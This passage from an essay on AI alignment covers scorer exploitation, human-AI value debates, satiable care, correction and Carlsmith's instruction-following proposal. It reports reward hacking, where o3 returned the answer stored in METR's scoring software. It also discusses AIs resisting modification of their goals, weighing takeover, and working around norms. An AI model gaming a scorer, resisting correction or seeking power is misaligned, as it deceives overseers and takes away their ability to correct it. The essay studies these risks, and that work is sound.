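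Turner also considered the worry that becoming more intelligent means considering more options, so an agent that keeps improving itself will eventually run the dangerous search. Turner again answers that an agent that cares about diamonds would not want to become more intelligent in a way that made it delude itself. It would therefore have to solve a version of the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner accepts this and expects the agent to have advantages that human developers lack. The jeweller's kind of agent would at least be trying to preserve the right concept, but an agent whose concept includes liemonds would be just as careful to pass that concept on.

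### Agents that exploit a scorer

Current AI agents exploit flaws in the rules people use to score them. METR, which tests the abilities of AI agents, reported in June 2025 that recent models had repeatedly cheated on its programming and research tasks. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to write a faster version of a program. Instead, it wrote code that found the correct answer stored in the scoring software and returned that.

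The models seemed to understand that the user did not want this. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour followed the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. The 2026 study of reward hacking in models that handle both pictures and text showed that the problem persists in later models.

The evaluation-child would behave in much the same way, since he too knows what his mother wants but does something else to get a high rating. These cases are therefore good evidence against the idea that an agent with an accurate concept of the task will do the task. They also show that agents can find flaws in an evaluator during ordinary work, without a researcher pointing them out.

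These results are much weaker evidence about whether an agent would exploit its own values. The scoring software belonged to METR, and nothing suggests that o3 cared about having a fast program. Someone who cheats on an exam in a subject they find boring isn't fooling themselves. To test Turner's claim, researchers would need a model that cares about some outcome for its own sake, and would have to offer it an imitation that is easier to get and that it can recognize as an imitation. If the model chose the imitation anyway, that would count against the claim.

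It is also unclear whether the models were trying to get a high score. Training may have rewarded cheating often enough to make it a habit. Turner has long stressed that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. One commenter noted that developers trained GPT-3 very hard to predict text, yet it showed no sign of trying to make its own text easy to predict. A habit of cheating and a desire for high scores would look alike on METR's tasks but might lead to different behaviour on unscored tasks.

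Flawed scorers also matter because developers use them to shape what a model comes to care about. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* identifies its main concern as a system in training that exploits the helper model meant to guide it, since this can corrupt the system's goals. The essay rates several popular training methods by how able and how motivated a system would be to exploit its helper, and finds at least some risk in all of them. It considers a finished system that has good goals but could be fooled by a clever attacker less of a concern. The value-child is such a system. But each time training rewards a model for fooling its scorer, developers become more likely to end up with an evaluation-child.

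## What optimized care for humans would preserve

An AI that cares slightly about people might go wrong like the agent that makes liemonds. If its concept of a person also covers something that takes fewer resources to make, it has a reason to make that instead, and it will believe it is being kind. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, argued about this online with Nate Soares and Oliver Habryka.

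Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. But he objected to what he saw as Soares and Yudkowsky's near-certainty that an AI would care too little about people to refrain from using their atoms for something else.

### Actual cows and cow-shaped objects

Christiano measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping existing weak agents get what they want. He argued that people have some of this kindness, since they care a little about whether actual cows get what cows want. If people only liked the look of cows, "highly optimized cow-shaped objects" would suit them better. Christiano thought that humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on such creatures, so it seemed strange to him to be 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

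Humans are only one example, and people tend to assume that their own quirks are common, for example by predicting that AIs will like art because humans do. Christiano replied that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether it will be kind, so humans are not asking it because of how they turned out. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents behind human kindness, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from this list, reasoning that if ten separate accidents each made humans a bit kinder, other minds would probably have some accidents of their own.

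He did find one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to work out when kindness doesn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Even so, training would remove kindness only if it were a handicap in training.

Another participant pointed out that people spend much more on eating animals than on protecting them. A little kindness doesn't help an animal if a stronger motive opposes it. Christiano had explicitly set such motives aside, since he was arguing only against the idea that an AI would kill people out of indifference.

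Soares accepted that even a trillionth of an AI's resources, spent in exactly the right way, might well give people alive today an enjoyable future, but he doubted that an AI would spend them that way. If it granted people's wishes, perhaps only the most careful wishers would come out alive and well. If it satisfied a baby's present preferences, it isn't clear whether it would let the baby grow up.

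Soares also doubted that people have the kindness Christiano described. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same five dollars could help the fish develop and learn the meaning of friendship. An agent can easily withhold even a tiny sum from a cause if it sees a better, closely related use for the money.

Christiano replied that if the creatures hated one kind of help, most people would try another. Soares thought the creatures might instead approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, like a teenager with the power to make a foolish philosophy permanent. He thought the helper could prevent this only by working out what the creatures would want if they were wiser. Christiano thought ordinary respect for their autonomy would at least be enough to avoid killing them all.

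During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that an AI with unplanned values would keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand, but had not settled on a figure. He was also partly persuaded that saying everyone will die could mislead people if it leaves out that an AI might store their minds and run them later.

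Consulting people protects them better against sudden harm than against gradual change. People can object to being killed, but someone who has changed a little each year may no longer object by the time it matters.

### The ideal human

Habryka, who runs an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, did not expect kindness to survive "cosmic levels of optimization pressure". If an AI was considerate towards something human-like, he expected it to have in mind a "superstimuli-human", an ideal it would find more deserving of kindness than any existing person. He speculated that for a language model, this might be a mind even better suited than ours to producing internet text. He would not regard many such beings as human.

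This ideal relates to real people roughly as the most face-like image relates to Grace's ordinary faces. But Habryka's argument depends more on reflection than on errors that a search exploits. He compared the AI to modern people, who might shock someone from a pre-modern society by doing nothing for the gods in the sky. Modern people do nothing for the gods because they stopped believing that "god" was a useful category, not because they decided to be harsh. An AI might similarly conclude that "existing", "weak" and "preference" are confused ideas. Habryka expected that, after enough thought, he too might give no special weight to people who were alive in 2022.

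Christiano thought this described utilitarians better than most people, and he did not believe humans would give up 99 percent of their kindness to existing creatures if they thought longer. Another participant said that an agent with some kindness would steer its own reflection away from results it would find horrifying. Habryka answered that the result would horrify him, not the AI.

The comparison with gods seems weaker than the rest of Habryka's case. People stopped making offerings when they concluded that the gods did not exist, whereas an AI that studied humans would find that they exist and object to being replaced. It might still stop caring about their objections, but for a different reason.

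In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the AI must care about people "in precisely the right way". They list ways it might care and still go wrong. It could keep people under the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or guide their development according to its own odd tastes. It could also count nearly every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals.

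The list shows that "caring a little" can mean many things, but it isn't meant as a set of predictions and doesn't show how likely each meaning is. An AI that had learned from human writing what help means would know that people didn't have nematodes in mind, though that knowledge might not motivate it. Small numbers make it easier to see which features of care matter.

### A budget for people

Suppose an agent sets aside 1,000,000 units of resources for people. A real person scores 1.0 under the agent's concept of care and takes 1,000 units to keep alive and well. A substitute, perhaps a crude simulation of a contented person, scores 0.6 but takes only 1 unit. If the agent adds up the scores, it can get 1,000 from a thousand people or 600,000 from a million substitutes.

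The agent knows that a real person is the better example, but it chooses the substitute because the substitute takes fewer resources. The substitute triggers a weaker response than a real person, so it isn't a superstimulus. A more accurate concept would help only if it lowered the substitute's score below 0.001, which is what a real person provides per unit of resources. At a score of 0.06, a million substitutes still add up to 60,000.

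Now suppose that 500 people are alive, and the agent wants these existing people to do well, up to the point where each has enough. Each of them can add at most 1.0 to the total, which takes 1,000 units, and nobody else can add anything. The highest possible total is 500, which takes 500,000 units. A substitute no longer has an advantage, because it adds nothing however many units the agent uses.

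This version makes two changes, and the agent needs both. The table shows what happens with each.

| What the agent cares about | What it does with 1,000,000 units | What happens to the 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| The total score, without limit | Makes 1,000,000 substitutes | It spends nothing on them |
| The total score, up to 500 | Makes 834 substitutes for 834 units | It spends nothing on them |
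| These 500 people, without limit | Spends 2,000 units on each | It keeps altering them to raise their scores |
| These 500 people, up to enough | Spends 1,000 units on each | They do well, and it has no reason to go further |

The second row assumes that the agent has some other use for whatever it saves. A limit on how much it wants means that satisfying it takes few resources, but substitutes still take the fewest. In the third row, the agent replaces nobody, but there is still a risk of a superstimulus within each person, because the agent keeps searching for the state of that person that scores highest.

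### Why a small share can still mean a hard search

An AI that devotes only a millionth of its resources to people can still optimize strongly for them. The small share limits how much the AI can build, but it doesn't limit how many options the AI compares first. Similarly, someone who spends a thousandth of their income on a birthday present can still look through every shop online.

A smaller budget doesn't reduce the substitutes' advantage either. With 1,000 units, the agent can support one person or make a thousand substitutes, so the scores are still 1 and 600. With 500 units, it can't support even one person.

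A capable planner has reason to think hard about even a minor concern for people, though it might not bother. Thinking takes it little effort, and it can use whatever resources it saves on people for its other goals. Those goals may also affect what it wants for people. Yudkowsky and Soares note that human conservationists might well remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonizing parasites from nature if they could. They expect that an AI with a preference for preserving humans would likewise want to make its own changes to them.

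Giving people a small weight also doesn't guarantee them a small share of resources. Suppose an agent values people and factories without limit, gives people a millionth of the weight it gives factories, and needs the same resources to produce either. It will spend everything on factories, because each unit of resources achieves more there by its standard. The agent will reserve a share for people only if its care has a limit, or if it resembles a group of separate motives that each control part of the resources, which is one of the ways Christiano described it.

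With a limit, even a tiny weight can be enough. If an agent values existing people doing well at a millionth of everything else it could achieve, it will look after them whenever this takes less than about a millionth of its resources. One participant estimated very roughly that sparing the Earth would delay an AI's expansion into space by a month, and Christiano thought that was about right. For an agent that doesn't mind waiting, the participant put the necessary weight within a few orders of magnitude of a trillionth. But an agent that values results 10 percent less for each year of delay would lose about 0.9 percent of its total value by waiting a month, nearly nine thousand times as much as a weight of one millionth would justify.

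Christiano pointed out that an impatient agent could freeze people and revive them later, and would sacrifice much less by doing so. Whether that counts as looking after them depends on what it revives.

### These people or this kind of thing

Caring about a type of thing, such as happiness, puts people at risk even when humans value that thing. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith points out that a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would in theory replace everyone with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human bodies use atoms inefficiently by that standard. Carlsmith instead describes niceness as giving some weight, for its own sake, to what the agents one deals with actually want.

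This kind of niceness requires an agent to respond to the preferences of those who already exist. An agent that only added up satisfied preferences could create millions of beings that want almost nothing and satisfy them all, which is the budget problem again.

People care both about individuals and about the types they belong to. One participant in the 2023 discussion would have spent much of their money to end factory farming but wouldn't have minded a future without chickens. That person cared about the welfare of individual chickens and hardly at all about the type. Another said that someone who loves their country's culture would probably change much of it if they could, but that few people would remake a friend to suit their own taste.

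The same person often cares about a particular dog and also selects for the traits they like in dogs. An owner won't exchange an old dog for a cuter one, but many buyers choose a flat-faced breed, and breeders have selected for flat faces until many pugs struggle to breathe. In the Gresham College lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, Jones (2026) compares this kind of history with what AI might do to humans. Jones's dogs are happy, well fed and free of chores, while their distant ancestors were wolves that hunted and took risks. Breeders can greatly change a type of animal while treating every animal they own kindly.

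An AI that cared only about existing individuals could do the same to later generations. It might choose who has children, or leave no room for any. Soares described even the good outcome that Christiano hoped for as "ultimately-childless". Extending the care to future people solves this, but it also lets the AI choose which people will exist, and it may choose those who need the fewest resources or who suit it best.

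The agent also has to decide what counts as the same individual. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that decides it can't spare much matter for people, scans their brains and runs the scans in a simulation. If its concept of "these people" includes the scans, looking after each of them might take 1 unit of resources instead of 1,000. Soares reported that most people he met doubted that such a copy would be them. Some would gladly accept it, so there may be no single correct concept for the agent to learn.

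An AI might also not come to care about individuals at all. The participant who brought up friendship thought it took its present form over a long period of cultural pressure, as people pushed back when others treated them badly. In this participant's view, no known training method gives developers comparable control, so an AI would care about people more as humans care about animals or cultures. Language models learn from a vast amount of writing about friendship, but they could know how friends treat each other without being anyone's friend.

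### When enough is enough

An AI with satiable care for people would stop at some level instead of always wanting more. Developers may already be unintentionally producing motives like this. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that many unintended motives could be easy to satisfy. For example, if an AI wanted a grader to give its behaviour a high score, its developers could simply supply the score. The paper proposes doing this as long as nobody catches the AI behaving dangerously and its work doesn't suffer. It concerns what an AI wants for itself, so it shows at most that limited wants are plausible, not that care for people would be limited.

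Carlsmith has also asked whether developers could give AIs values that saturate. People sometimes hope that selfish human desires will saturate once everyone is rich enough, leaving room for more generous ones. Carlsmith considers this a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended, so the human case offers little support for the idea that AI values could saturate.

An AI can put unlimited effort into even a limited goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in a passage that Carlsmith discusses, that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that nothing fully satisfies. They add that an AI can always use more matter to get what it wants a little more reliably. Suppose the 500 people are doing well and have a 99 percent chance of continuing to do well. An agent that wants to be surer could use more resources to reach 99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent, and it might find that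 people are safest when it doesn't let them go anywhere.

The obvious remedy is to make the agent content with a set probability too, but that probability has to cover the whole period that matters. If the agent accepts a 1 percent risk of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster within a century is about 63 percent.

The agent's concept of doing well can also be flawed. Suppose a person who is mildly sedated and says they are content gets a full score under that concept, and keeping someone in that state takes 10 units of resources instead of 1,000. The agent can then satisfy its care for all 500 people with 5,000 units. It cares about the right individuals and there is a limit to what it wants for them, but it has still found a substitute for their wellbeing. Satiable care removes the agent's reason to seek the highest score, but the agent still has a reason to reach a sufficient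 score with as few resources as possible.

### Whether people can correct the carer

If the 500 people could refuse the sedation, most presumably would before it began. Christiano's reply to Soares is strong because the helper doesn't need a perfect idea of what is good for people if they can tell it when it gets things wrong.

If an agent tries to minimize the number of objections, it can help people in ways they like, or it can persuade them, distract them or gradually turn them into people who don't object. Their approval becomes another score to optimize. A refusal protects people better if it stops the plan, however valuable the agent thinks the plan is, and if the agent can't prepare people to say yes.

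Soares's example of people who approve every step is still difficult. Suppose the agent offers to make someone slightly less anxious each year. After the first year, it is asking someone it has already altered. Requiring the original person to approve the whole course in advance would prevent this, but it would also prevent changes that people welcome only after they have grown. Some of those affected, such as babies, can't give approval at all.

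Yudkowsky and Soares agree that correction is important. They think developers could in principle one day point an AI at whatever people are trying to do, without listing every human value, but that in practice it matters much more that the AI lets people modify it after they notice a mistake. They think this is hard because an AI with a goal tends to resist changes to that goal, as the agent that makes liemonds might. In their view, willingness to be modified would impair the AI's ability to pursue its goal, and they doubt that this willingness would last as the AI became more capable.

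In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a different objection, which applies even if the AI always listens. He argues that people are not free as long as the AI can interfere in their choices without regard for their interests, however kindly it behaves, just as a kind owner's pet is still a pet. A person's objection to the AI's care is a weak safeguard if it works only because the AI chooses to respect it, since the AI might later choose otherwise. But someone who accepts Sparrow's view of freedom could still greatly prefer being a pet to being replaced by a million simulations.

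The AI could reduce this dependence by leaving people alone. A participant in the 2023 discussion suggested that kindness to a weaker agent roughly means giving it some resources and not intervening. Carlsmith compares this with ordinary liberal tolerance. A neighbour who fills their garage with paperclips may be wasting space, but that doesn't give anyone the right to take over the garage and put it to better use.

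Non-interference protects people from optimized care better than most kinds of care, because the agent isn't looking for ways to improve them, but it doesn't protect them from each other. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a simulated world that the AI leaves alone, where the first people to master their surroundings become permanent dictators. The AI would also have to keep its other projects from damaging the place where people live, so leaving them alone may require more than doing nothing.

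### Reliable motives that are not human

Carlsmith's November 2025 essay avoids much of this problem by not asking an AI to optimize for people's welfare. In Carlsmith's summary, AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter.

Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that if an AI optimizes the long-term future extremely hard for slightly wrong values, the result will be nearly worthless to humans. Values that give weight to how things go by other people's standards may be an exception, though Carlsmith has some sympathy for the worry that these would also be hard to get right. He therefore proposes that developers aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power, rather than one that people would trust to run the future.

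An AI that runs the future is safe only if the world it likes best is a good one. The standard is lower for an AI that follows instructions. It is safe if, whenever it actually has a chance to seize power, it either does as it was told or fails in some less dangerous way, such as behaving oddly or becoming useless. An alien concept is sure to give strange results on some inputs, but it leads to catastrophe only if the AI actually receives one of those inputs and responds by seeking power.

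Carlsmith sets out what would make an AI choose to take over. The AI would weigh how much it wants what power would bring against its satisfaction with the best acceptable alternative, its aversion to the means it would have to use, and its fear of what would happen if the attempt failed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of the AI's preferences will be open-ended, but this shows only that the AI would have some reason to take over. That reason is enough if taking over has almost no downside for the AI, as might be true for one far more powerful than everyone else. It may not be enough for a less capable AI that people can still restrict.

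Carlsmith takes several objections seriously. An AI that is averse to lying may find a way to gain power without lying, and there may always be another way however many are blocked. If the aversion is too weak, a large enough prize will outweigh it. If it is absolute, the AI may become obsessed with reducing even the tiniest chance that something it does counts as a lie. The AI might also build a second AI without the aversion.

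A reader added that people follow norms partly because they want to think well of themselves, and that training an AI to complete hard tasks may not produce a similar motive. If it doesn't, the norms would only be an external constraint on the AI's planning, and the AI would find more ways around them as it got better at planning. This seems most worrying for an AI with a difficult long-term task, since every rule it follows makes the task a little harder.

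Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people find safer ways to build stronger ones. He still calls it "extremely scary" to rely on powerful systems with motives that nobody understands, and urges developers not to build superintelligence that way.

In the budget example, people would decide how to spend the 1,000,000 units and ask an AI of this kind for help, rather than letting it spend them on people as it thought best. A substitute that scored well on the AI's concept of a person would therefore give it no reason to replace anyone. This only partly answers Sparrow, because people would still rely on the AI's motives to keep it obedient. Carlsmith also wants developers to limit what the AI can do, which would make them less dependent on its goodwill. Such limits are easiest to enforce on weaker systems, and a system strong enough to optimize the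 whole future could probably get past most of them.
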